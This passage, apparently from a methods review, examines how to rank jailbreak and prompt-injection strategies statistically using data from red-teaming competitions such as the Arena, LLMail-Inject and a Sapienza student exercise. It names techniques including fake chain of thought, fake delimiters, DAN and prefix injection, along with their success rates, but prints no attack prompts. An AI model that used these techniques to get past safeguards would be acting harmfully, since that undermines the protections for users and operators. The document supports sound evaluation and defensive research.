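Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the standard correction for this, the design effect. If attempts come in groups of size m, and the correlation between attempts in a group is ρ, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor of

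1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4. The Arena's groups are so large that even tiny correlations matter. With 4,800 attempts per person, a correlation of 0.0013 would produce a factor of 7.3, the value of φ.

The groups also tend to be larger for the more common strategies. Suppose that K people each make an equal share of a strategy's n attempts, so that m is n/K. For small ρ, the variance of the strategy's rate is then approximately

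p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)ρ/K

The second term doesn't shrink as n grows, and it acts exactly like the τ² in the additive correction, although it has nothing to do with the strategy's merit. If each strategy had its own 50 people, a ρ of 0.0084 would account for the whole τ of 0.24 points. With that ρ, people's true success rates would have a standard deviation of 1.7 points around an average of 3.4%, which seems quite possible in a contest with both professionals and beginners. The same people actually used many strategies, which reduces this effect, but they contributed very unequally, which increases it.

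Even the low rate of "redefine real words" could partly reflect who used it. If ten people with this spread of skill had made all 34,273 attempts, the strategy would be 2.8 standard errors below the centre instead of 15.5. The paper doesn't report how many people used each strategy, but it says some participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy. The organisers left these in because they saw no clearly right way to remove duplicates.

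Someone with the full records could use clustered standard errors, which estimate uncertainty from differences between groups of trials instead of between single trials. In one real example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), clustered standard errors were up to three times as large as ordinary ones, close to the Arena's factor of 2.7.

Kaur goes further and argues that a hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the results of the last, count as one trial. That seems too strict for describing what happened in the Arena, where each attempt had its own outcome. But it is closer to the right count for predicting how well a strategy would work for new attackers.

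### When success decides the sample size

Clustered standard errors widen an interval, but they don't correct a rate that the attackers' choices have distorted. Cluster size is called informative when the results in a group are related to how many members it has. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the example of pregnant animals exposed to a poison. The most susceptible mothers may have both more pups with birth defects and smaller litters, so counting every pup equally gives those mothers too little weight. Standard hierarchical models assume that cluster size is not informative.

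The Arena's strategies show little sign of a link between sample size and success rate. The nine strategies with the fewest attempts have an average success rate of 3.2%, compared with 3.5% for both the middle nine and the nine with the most attempts. Excluding the two smallest samples raises the 3.2% to 3.6%. There is therefore no good reason to shrink the rates of rarely used strategies towards a lower target, which is what Medicare's critics wanted for small hospitals.

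But sample size could still depend on success within a strategy. The organisers noticed that successes against several models began to accumulate faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because people were reusing attacks that had worked. One person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, that presented the task as a simulation. If the attacks were labelled correctly, these variations on a single idea make up at least 18% of the about 340 successes for the strategy "frame as simulation, game, or fictional context".

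Reuse can greatly inflate a strategy's success rate. Suppose 100 people each try their own version of a strategy 20 times. Ninety versions have a true success rate of 1% and ten have a rate of 10%, so the average version works 1.9% of the time. If the ten people with good versions then make 480 more attempts each, the strategy's expected rate over all attempts is 7.6%. That figure correctly describes the attempts, but it is four times the rate of the average version.

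Other competitions give people a reason to stop after a success, which distorts rates in a different way. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to an AI email assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorised message. Teams could attack dozens of combinations of model, defence and email setup. Prizes depended on which combinations a team solved and how early, so a team had little reason to keep attacking one it had already solved.

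The researchers argue that the ASR mixes up the difficulty of a defence with the effort teams put into it. They prefer the team success rate, the share of teams attempting a combination that eventually solved it. For the teams that succeeded, they also counted the submissions before the first success. The last column below shows the standard deviation that these counts would have if every attempt had the same chance of success:

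| Defence | Average failures before first success | Standard deviation | Expected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 88.9 | 426.2 | 89.4 |
| TaskTracker (reads a model's internal activity) | 159.3 | 518.5 | 159.8 |
| LLM judge | 506.2 | 948.5 | 506.7 |

The standard deviations are 1.9 to 4.8 times as large as expected. Some teams succeeded almost immediately while others needed thousands of attempts, so no single success rate describes them all.

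The average of 88.9 failures leaves out every team that gave up, so converting it to a success rate of 1 in 89.9, or 1.1%, overstates the true rate. Suppose that 1,000 teams each have a 1% chance of success per attempt, and stop at their first success or after 100 failures. About 634 teams succeed, after 42 attempts on average. Counting only those teams gives a rate of 2.4%. Averaging every team's own success rate gives 4.4%, because a team that succeeds on its second attempt counts as 50%. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives the correct 1%.

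Even that calculation is misleading if teams differ in skill. If half the teams have a true rate of 10% and half have 1%, and all continue until they succeed, the skilled teams stop after about 10 attempts and the others after about 100. The combined rate is 2 successes per 110 attempts, or 1.8%, although the average team's rate is 5.5%. Stopping at success therefore gives skilled attackers too little weight, and reusing successful attacks has the opposite effect. The Arena's table doesn't separate attempts by person, so the extent of either problem can't be determined from it.

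### Differences in setting and target

The Arena's strategies also faced different mixes of agents. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents using tools, 3.13% against agents operating a computer and 2.51% against coding agents. If one strategy made 78% of its attempts against tool-using agents and 22% against coding agents, and an equally good strategy did the reverse, their success rates would differ by 1.3 points, the same as the gap between first place and 24th.

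The choice of target model could matter even more. Moving one attempt in six from Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise a strategy's success rate by about 1.3 points. The organisers found no sign that more people had attacked the weaker models, but the mix of targets may still have differed between strategies.

There is some evidence that case mix affected the ranking. The top three strategies differed almost completely between the three settings. Only "chain harmful shell command with benign commands" made the top three in more than one setting, yet it is ninth in the overall table. It may rank low there because people used it mostly against coding agents, where every strategy had lower rates.

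Dover and Schopflocher (2011), in *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance*, argue that analysts should try to explain overdispersion before they widen a funnel to allow for it. They plotted road deaths in 70 areas of Alberta, Canada, and found six outside the 99.8% limits, but none after they adjusted for age, sex, seat belt use and type of road. Adjusting for setting, target model and attacker might also bring many of the Arena's strategies inside the limits.

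Outsiders can't make this adjustment without the full data, which the organisers gave to the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mentions that the data include attack strategies and that CAISI will use them to advise on the design of future competitions.

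### Rerunning the successful attacks

The organisers also ran a more controlled test, in which they picked 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of source model and scenario, and tried them on the 13 original models and two new ones. Each attack got about the same number of trials, however popular its strategy had been.

Three strategies now led with success rates of around 30%: "fake syntax and delimiters" (previously fourth in the main table), "user provided malicious tool call string" (previously sixth), and "fake user and assistant messages" (previously eighth). "Fake chain of thought", previously first, fell behind them at 27%, and the organisers suggest that models may expect different formats for their reasoning.

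The three-point gap may be due to chance. "Fake chain of thought" accounts for about 185 of the 2,679 attacks if its share of attacks is the same as its share of all successes. An attack that works on one model will often work on others, so the standard error is between 0.8 points, if all the reruns are independent, and 3.3 points, if each attack either succeeds on every model or fails on every model.

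Every attack in this test had already succeeded once, so the results show how well a strategy's successes carry over to other models, while the main table shows how often people succeeded with it. A strategy could be hard to get right but very reliable once it works. The organisers advise caution because most of the attacks came from the less robust models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 344 of them and Claude Opus 4.5 for only 44. The attacks from Claude Opus 4.5 were much more effective, with success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models.

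The organisers give further reasons for caution about the whole competition. They judged each attempt only once, although a successful attack often failed when rerun on the same model. They also turned off the models' reasoning by default, so they don't know whether "fake chain of thought" would do as well against models that reason before they answer.

### What a defender can take from the table

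"Fake chain of thought" would have a simultaneous 95% rank interval of 1 to 13 if the attempts were independent and each counted toward only one strategy. With standard errors 2.7 times as large, the interval is 1 to 26, because only "redefine real words" is surely worse. That interval is too wide if some of the spread between strategies is real, but 1 to 13 is certainly too narrow.

The table supports the claim that "redefine real words" did worse than most other strategies in this competition. It is much weaker evidence that the strategy is bad, since most of the attempts using it might have come from a few unskilled people. The low rates for "emotional manipulation" and "multilingual text" are reasons to run more trials, not to drop those strategies from a test suite.

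A defender probably loses little by ignoring the order of the other 24 strategies. Their rates run from 3.0% to 4.3%, so even if every difference were real, the best would work less than 1.5 times as often as the worst. By comparison, the most and least robust models differed by a factor of 17.

More rounds could show whether the order is stable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. If "fake chain of thought" came first again with different participants, that would be better evidence than another hundred thousand attempts by the same 50 people. Organisers could also ask a random group of participants to try each strategy a fixed number of times against the same models and scenarios. Even a few hundred such attempts per strategy would remove most of the doubt about whether the ranking reflects who chose each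 strategy, although distinguishing 3.5% from 4.3% would take thousands.

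## Hierarchical models tried on AI evaluations

Most of the methods applied to the Arena's table were designed for hospitals. Researchers have begun to test some of them on AI data, mainly on question-answering benchmarks. The simplest fix, using a better interval when the sample is small, is also the best tested.

### Intervals with 3 to 100 trials

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent trials is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this interval works with few trials. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), making 80,000 in total. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them.

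Even with 100 trials, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same setup gives about 77% for ten trials and 50% for three. With samples that small, most of the misses come from data sets with no successes or no failures, where the interval has zero width. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did badly. If all ten trials fail, every resample contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too.

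Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals from the beta distribution both had close to 95% coverage at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The test favored the Bayesian interval, which assumes that all rates are equally likely, because the simulation drew the true rates that way. The researchers therefore also tried true rates that were mostly high or mostly low, and the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the textbook one.

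Bowyer and colleagues also simulated a harder case, in which questions came in groups, each with its own success rate, as when several questions are about one passage of text. Even clustered standard errors, which might help with the Arena's data, gave intervals that missed the true rate too often when samples were small. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. This model again had the advantage of matching how the data were generated. Still, the failure of clustered standard errors suggests they may be unreliable for any red team whose trials come from a handful of requests or attackers.

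### What HiBayES pools

Researchers at AISI went further and built a general hierarchical model for evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, start from a binomial model, in which the number of correct answers depends on the number of questions and a success rate p. They then build up the log-odds of p in levels:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = overall mean + AI model effect + domain effect + subdomain effect

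For example, coding might be a domain and a single coding benchmark a subdomain. The software estimates how much the effects vary at each level. It pulls each benchmark's estimate towards the average for its domain, each domain's estimate towards the average for that AI model, and each AI model's estimate towards the overall mean. As in the simple shrinkage formula, the pull is stronger when there are fewer answers. A red team could use jailbreak families as one level and individual techniques as the next.

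In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). Dividing all correct answers by all questions would give about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. HiBayES put the overall rate about halfway between the two domain rates, which avoids the problem a pooled average causes in a funnel plot.

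The example is a weak test of shrinkage because both samples are large. Ordinary 95% intervals would run from 44.2% to 49.8% and from 83.1% to 84.9%, almost the same as the model's. The paper contrasts its intervals with the much narrower standard errors, but a range of one standard error either way is always about half as wide as a 95% interval. When the researchers compared two AI models on four benchmarks, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests gave similar estimates of the differences.

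In their last example, which is closer to red teaming, four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, an agent benchmark, with about ten runs per task. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution as Feng and colleagues did for jailbreak requests, fitted the results better than a plain binomial model. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on a mathematics test and a tool-use benchmark. The beta distribution doesn't always fit jailbreak results, however. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and no single beta distribution could represent both groups.

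In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule would be a bad choice for jailbreak rankings. Technique W from the earlier example, with 4 successes in 10 trials, has an interval of about 12% to 43% after shrinkage. The rule would make W equivalent to both X, at 30%, and Y, at 25%, when the data show only that W needs more trials.

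### Comparing HiBayES with the cluster bootstrap

A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with ordinary intervals, a bootstrap that resamples single items, and a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups, such as a task with all its runs. The methods that ignored groups gave biased estimates and could show significant differences between AI models where none existed.

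The cluster bootstrap accounted for groups, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were only a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's, which is useful when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

However, a stable estimate can still be wrong. A method that always estimated an effect of zero would be perfectly stable. Shrinkage stabilizes estimates partly by pulling them toward an average, and on a real benchmark nobody knows the true effect. The factor of four is therefore weaker evidence than a simulation with known answers or the test George and colleagues ran on new heart attack patients.

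### Prompts that resemble each other

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, tested their predictions on data left out of the fitting. They took four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, an open-source security scanner, and ran each prompt 25 times on two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B.

Many prompts in such sets are near copies of each other. The researchers estimate that treating them all as independent overstates the effective sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar numbers. It assumes every prompt in a group has the same success rate, then averages the groups' rates with equal weight. Since nobody knows the right number of groups, it tries many and gives more weight to those that fit the results better.

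The table compares the average prediction error of a model with one success rate for all prompts with that of the grouped model:

| Attack set | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI escape | 45.5 → 12.2 (−73%) | 33.0 → 19.6 (−41%) |
| Repeat | 22.0 → 13.8 (−37%) | 17.9 → 12.8 (−28%) |
| Package hallucination | 8.4 → 6.3 (−25%) | 7.6 → 6.0 (−21%) |
| Latent injection | 22.5 → 21.7 (−4%) | 22.8 → 18.2 (−20%) |

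The improvement therefore ranges from 4% to 73%. Llewellyn and colleagues conclude that grouping matters most when prompts depend strongly on each other and some groups are much larger than others. If most prompts in a set are variations on one idea, the set's raw success rate mainly measures how well that idea works.

Grouping prompts with similar wording doesn't always reduce error much. Of the four sets, the latent injection prompts clustered most strongly, but grouping them barely helped with Mamba. Even when people grouped them by hand, the error only fell to 18.9. Prompts that looked alike probably had different success rates, which violates the method's main assumption. The benefit also depends on the target model, since grouping the same prompts reduced the error by different amounts for the two models.

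Grouping prompts by idea can reverse a comparison. On the ANSI escape prompts, the raw success rate was 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia, so Mamba looked clearly more vulnerable. With grouping, the rates were 26% and 24%. With hand-made groups, they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Part of the change comes from counting every idea equally instead of every prompt, which measures a different quantity. A red team comparing two techniques would also have to choose which quantity to estimate.

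### NIST's advice and the case for simpler tools

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cautiously favours hierarchical models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises its February 2026 report, AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). A red team likewise has to choose whether to estimate success for only the requests it tested or for requests in general.

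NIST tried mixed models on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. A mixed model includes both random effects, which come from a shared distribution and are shrunk toward its mean, and fixed effects, which are estimated without pooling. The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. This precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which analysts can check.

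The hierarchical models also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the AI models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but they answered individual questions more consistently in one of them. NIST calls mixed models "one promising approach".

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) chose a frequentist approach for evalstats, a software package for small evaluations, mostly for practical reasons. Frequentist methods treat the true rate as fixed, without assigning probabilities to it, and are designed to be right in a stated share of repeated samples. Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, so Arawjo wanted software that picks a suitable method automatically. He selected the defaults by simulation and kept p-values because many journals and researchers may expect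 them. He also considers mixed models hard to fit to small samples.

Arawjo also found that Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions gets worse above about 125 questions, possibly because of how it is computed. The method makes 10,000 random guesses at the true rates and weights them by how well they fit the data, but fewer guesses come close as the amount of data grows. If that is the reason, more guesses would help. Arawjo acknowledges that some of the intervals in evalstats are technically Bayesian, and none of his reasons is an objection to shrinkage itself.

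Luettgau and colleagues promise stable estimates from their package with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, while evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15. Both policies can make sense, because a hierarchical model borrows information from other groups. A red team that has tried a new technique ten times can borrow from its many trials of thirty older ones, whereas someone comparing two prompts on 12 questions has almost nothing to borrow from.

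### How many techniques are enough

To shrink one technique's rate, the analyst needs to know how much techniques differ. Suppose that a red team has tested some techniques so thoroughly that it knows their true rates, which have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. These techniques are themselves a sample, so the spread among all techniques could be different. If true rates are roughly normal, the 95% intervals for that spread are as follows. The last column shows what they imply for a new technique with 4 successes in 10 trials, if we treat the mean as known:

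| Techniques tested | Standard deviation among all techniques | Shrunk rate for 4 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 to 28.7 points | 23.7 to 36.8% |
| 10 | 6.9 to 18.3 points | 24.6 to 33.5% |
| 20 | 7.6 to 14.6 points | 25.3 to 31.4% |
| 100 | 8.8 to 11.6 points | 26.5 to 29.2% |

Data from five techniques barely determine how far to shrink the estimates. With twenty, the remaining doubt about shrinkage is about six percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty from having only ten trials. There is no sharp minimum, but ten to twenty well-tested techniques seem a reasonable starting point. A red team needs more older techniques if those also have small samples.

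Underestimating the spread is especially harmful because it makes the shrinkage too strong and the intervals too narrow. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) suggests this may explain the artificially narrow intervals in simulations with 100 units. It also notes that a common type of 95% shrinkage interval can contain the true value as little as 74% of the time when noise is large compared with the real differences.

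A fully Bayesian model allows for uncertainty about the spread, but it needs a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the results. With few techniques, the prior can determine the result. In the HiBayES example with coding and reasoning, the prior gave only about a 5% chance that the standard deviation between domains was above 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The two domains differed by 1.8. The example had thousands of answers, which were enough to outweigh the prior, but ten trials would be too few to do so.

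Suppose a red team copied that prior and had too few techniques to change it much. At an average success rate of 20%, a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds is only 1.6 percentage points. Shrinkage would act like adding 625 imaginary trials to each technique, instead of the 16 in the running example, and the estimate for a technique with 4 successes in 10 would fall from 40% to 20.3%. Luettgau and colleagues used wider priors for some effects in the GAIA example. They also recommend checking what results a prior implies before fitting the model, and argue that an openly stated prior at least lets others criticise it. A red team could also publish the ranking under two or three priors, so readers can see which positions depend on the prior.

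### No ranking of jailbreaks yet

No published study appears to have ranked jailbreak techniques with a hierarchical model that estimates how much the techniques differ and shrinks their rates accordingly. Feng et al. and Llewellyn et al. pool across requests or prompts, so neither model uses one technique's results to improve the estimate for another.

Two studies of attacks on models that accept images and text come closer. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) includes attack strategy in a mixed model, but as a fixed effect, so the estimate for a strategy with few trials doesn't draw on the other strategies' results. It treats prompts as random effects, with a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds. If an average prompt succeeds 20% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier succeeds 63% of the time, and one a standard deviation harder succeeds 3.5% of the time. With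 differences that large, the choice of prompts could easily decide a ranking. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses a Bayesian mixed model, but with a fixed prior for the techniques instead of a distribution estimated from their results.

In a neighbouring field, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) ranks types of security risk by how often they appear in reported incidents and publishes Bayesian intervals for the ranks. Some of the 90% intervals run from 6th to 20th place.

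Even with a good hierarchical model of jailbreaks, an analyst would still have to decide how to turn its estimates into a ranking. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a review of shrinkage in economics, describes a rule that lets the analyst leave a pair unordered. The analyst gains 1 − κ for a correct order, loses κ for a wrong one and gets nothing for leaving the pair unordered. If the more likely order has probability p of being right, choosing it gains p(1 − κ) − (1 − p)κ = p − κ on average, so the analyst should order a pair only when p is above κ.

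With κ at 80% and the earlier assumptions about true rates, the rule ranks X above Y, because X is better with a probability of about 99%. It leaves W unordered relative to both, because the probability is only 60% that X is better than W and 64% that W is better than Y. Grades can't represent this result, because if W shares a grade with both X and Y, then X and Y must share one too. The analyst has to either give X and Y the same grade despite strong evidence that X is better, or separate W from at least one of them, which W's ten trials don't justify.

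## One small red-team table analysed in four ways

The four tools are easiest to compare on a small table with published counts. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) gives such a table for a red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome. According to the paper's project page, 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model with 7 billion parameters. They worked on nine tasks, such as making the model reveal a hidden word.

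The exercise produced 1,364 dialogues, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them. Each trial is a whole dialogue, with about three attacking prompts on average. The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand, using seven families of technique. They added a category for direct requests with no technique and another for automatic attacks, which reuse triggers that earlier studies found by automated search.

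| Category | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate | Standard errors from 13.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% | 2.1 |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% | 1.5 |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% | 1.3 |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% | 0.4 |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% | −0.1 |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% | −1.2 |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | −0.7 |
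| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% | −1.4 |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | −2.2 |

Many dialogues have several labels, so the row totals of 2,457 dialogues and 330 successes count some dialogues more than once. These totals give an overall success rate of 13.4%, which the calculations below use as their common centre. The calculations at first treat the rows as independent samples.

### Shrinkage almost removes the lead

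The squares of the last column add up to 17.3. If all nine categories had the same true rate, the sum would be about 8. The moment formula from the funnel-plot section turns the excess into a between-category variance:

τ² = (17.27 − 8) / 17,271 = 0.00054

The true rates therefore have an estimated standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Shrinkage with this value has the same effect as adding 217 imaginary dialogues with a 13.4% success rate to each row. The top two categories become

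automatic attacks: 13.4 + 51/(51 + 217) × 10.1 = 15.4%

data poisoning: 13.4 + 198/(198 + 217) × 3.7 = 15.2%

Their gap falls from 6.4 points to less than 0.2. That result depends on including "no technique" when estimating how much techniques differ, and an analyst could reasonably leave it out because it is a control. Without it, the standard deviation drops to 1.8 points, and both categories end up at 14.9%.

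Nine categories are also too few to estimate the spread well. A 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from zero to about 8.6 points. The estimate for automatic attacks shrinks all the way to 13.4% if the standard deviation is zero, but only to about 21% if it is 8.6 points, which preserves most of their lead.

### Rank intervals

If the simulation from the fertility-clinic section draws each category's true rate from a beta distribution, automatic attacks come first in about 85% of rounds and data poisoning in about 11%. Even so, the 95% rank interval for automatic attacks runs from 1st to 4th. Privilege escalation, with 100 dialogues, could rank anywhere from 2nd to 9th.

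The comparison table below gives the interval for every row. The better end of the encoding interval falls almost exactly between 3rd and 4th, so it may change between simulation runs.

### Thirty-six pairs and no clear winner

Nine categories form 36 pairs. Fisher's exact test suits them because some of the counts are small. It takes the total number of successes in two categories as given and calculates how often chance would divide them at least as unevenly as observed. For example, automatic attacks and "no technique" had 19 successes between them in 161 dialogues, split 12 to 7. Chance would produce a split at least as extreme 0.31% of the time.

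Six pairs have p-values below 0.05:

| Pair | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks, no technique | 0.0031 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Data poisoning, no technique | 0.0081 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| Impersonation, no technique | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0042 |
| Automatic attacks, encoding | 0.0152 | 0.0015 | 0.0056 |
| Automatic attacks, goal conflict | 0.026 | 0.0016 | 0.0069 |
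| Persuasion, no technique | 0.034 | 0.0016 | 0.0083 |

None of these pairs passes either correction. The first pair comes closest, and an ordinary z-test would give it a p-value of 0.0017, just above the threshold. Because no pair differs clearly, the counting method for simultaneous rank intervals gives every category an interval of 1 to 9.

The results would have been clearer if the researchers had planned only to compare each of the other eight categories with "no technique". Holm's first threshold would then be 0.05/8, or 0.0063, and automatic attacks would pass. Data poisoning would just miss the second threshold of 0.0071. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, automatic attacks, data poisoning and impersonation would all significantly beat "no technique". The data are good enough to show that some techniques help, but not to rank the techniques.

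### The four results side by side

On a funnel plot centred on 13.4%, the "no technique" category falls below the lower 95% limit, and automatic attacks lie almost exactly on the upper 95% limit. All categories are within the 99.8% limits.

| Published order | Published rate | Shrunk rate (position) | 95% rank interval | Clear differences before and after Holm | Funnel, 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
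| 1. Automatic attacks | 23.5% | 15.4% (1st) | 1–4 | 3, then 0 | On the upper limit |
| 2. Data poisoning | 17.2% | 15.2% (2nd) | 1–6 | 1, then 0 | Inside |
| 3. Impersonation | 15.1% | 14.7% (3rd) | 2–6 | 1, then 0 | Inside |
| 4. Persuasion | 14.4% | 14.0% (4th) | 2–7 | 1, then 0 | Inside |
| 5. Cognitive overload | 13.1% | 13.3% (5th) | 2–8 | 0 | Inside |
| 6. Goal conflict | 11.9% | 12.3% (7th) | 4–8 | 1, then 0 | Inside |
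| 7. Privilege escalation | 11.0% | 12.7% (6th) | 2–9 | 0 | Inside |
| 8. Encoding | 9.4% | 11.8% (8th) | 4–9 | 1, then 0 | Inside |
| 9. No technique | 6.4% | 11.1% (9th) | 6–9 | 4, then 0 | Below the lower limit |

Shrinkage brings all the rates within about four points of each other but barely changes the published order. Only goal conflict and privilege escalation swap places, because privilege escalation has fewer dialogues. The rank intervals show how uncertain that order is, which a reader could miss by looking only at the shrunk ranking, but they don't show how close the shrunk rates are.

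The project page's slightly different tally of the exercise, 195 successes in 1,398 dialogues, provides another check. Automatic attacks are still first at 23.5%, but persuasion rises from fourth to second at 17.1%, and data poisoning drops to third at 16.9%. The extra dialogues can't explain all the changes, because impersonation falls from 15.1% to 14.3%, and 24 more failures would have lowered it only to 14.6%. The researchers probably relabelled some dialogues too. Second place therefore depended partly on how people sorted the dialogues, which none of the four tools takes into account.

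### Shared dialogues and shared attackers

The average dialogue has 1.8 labels, so the rows aren't the separate samples that Fisher's test assumes. As with the Arena's strategies, correcting for this would require knowing how many dialogues each pair of rows shares.

A bigger worry is that each person made repeated attempts, so the tables probably understate the uncertainty. The 48 students contributed about 28 dialogues each, and some dialogues may even share an opening because the paper counts branches of conversations. If students typically contributed ten dialogues to a category, a correlation of 0.13 between outcomes from the same student would multiply the sampling variances by about 2.2. The estimate of τ² would then be zero, and shrinkage would put all nine categories at 13.4%.

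The mix of tasks each technique was used on may also have affected the ranking, because the tasks differed in difficulty. On one task, students tried to bypass an arbitrary restriction and succeeded in 48% of dialogues.

### Two small composites

Giarrusso and colleagues also single out some combinations of techniques with high success rates. "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, a well-known group of jailbreaks, succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues. Prefix injection combined with objective juxtaposition, both from the goal-conflict family, succeeded in 6 of 20. When these two entries are added to the nine categories, they rank first and second in the resulting table of eleven.

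How far they fall under shrinkage depends almost entirely on the prior. The table uses two priors, both with a mean of 13.4%. The narrow prior has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, estimated from the nine categories. The wide prior has a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier examples, and is equivalent to only about 12 imaginary dialogues.

| | DAN | Prefix injection with objective juxtaposition | Automatic attacks |
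|---|---|---|---|
| Successes / dialogues | 7 / 22 | 6 / 20 | 12 / 51 |
| Observed rate | 31.8% (1st) | 30.0% (2nd) | 23.5% (3rd) |
| Shrunk rate, narrow prior | 15.1% (3rd) | 14.8% (4th) | 15.4% (1st) |
| Shrunk rate, wide prior | 25.5% (1st) | 23.9% (2nd) | 21.7% (3rd) |
| 95% rank interval among eleven | 1–4 | 1 to 5 or 6 | 1–6 |
| p-value against no technique | 0.0023 | 0.0054 | 0.0031 |
| Funnel, 95% limits | Outside | Just inside | On the limit |

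These p-values need a harsher correction than planned comparisons would, because the researchers picked the composites after seeing the results. Their taxonomy has 50 techniques, which form 1,225 possible pairs. Even a Bonferroni correction for only 50 tests would set the threshold at 0.001, which neither composite meets.

The wide prior seems more sensible for individual techniques. The narrow one describes differences between whole families, and a family's rate averages over many techniques, some strong and some weak, so individual techniques should vary more than families do.

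The results for prefix injection support this. It succeeded 19 times, a rate of 31.1%, which implies 61 dialogues. The goal-conflict family it belongs to ranks sixth, with a rate of 11.9%, which would drop to 9.8% (55 in 563) without those dialogues. The gap of about 21 points between prefix injection and the rest of its family is larger than the gap between the best and worst rows of the published table.

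Prefix injection has nearly the same observed rate as DAN, but almost three times as many dialogues. It ranks above both composites and all nine categories under either prior, with estimated rates of 17.3% under the narrow prior and 28.3% under the wide one. Fisher's test against "no technique" gives a p-value of about 0.00003, which would easily remain significant after a correction for 50 techniques. The evidence is weaker if only a few skilled students used prefix injection, but it is still the most promising candidate in the paper, and a reader who saw only the family table would miss it.

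### Trials needed to separate first from second

Suppose that the observed rates of automatic attacks and data poisoning, 23.5% and 17.2%, were exactly true. The number of trials that each needs for an 80% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first factor is 7.85, the second is 0.322 and the squared gap is 0.00404, so n is about 630 attempts per technique. The exercise had 51 for one and 198 for the other. A Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs would roughly double the requirement, to 1,300 each, and it would rise further if the same people made similar attempts.

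The gap has the largest effect on the number of trials needed because the formula squares it. If the true gap were half as large, a red team would need about four times as many trials. Running them would probably be a mistake, since a three-point difference between two broad categories would hardly change how anyone defends a model.

### Sending new trials where they help most

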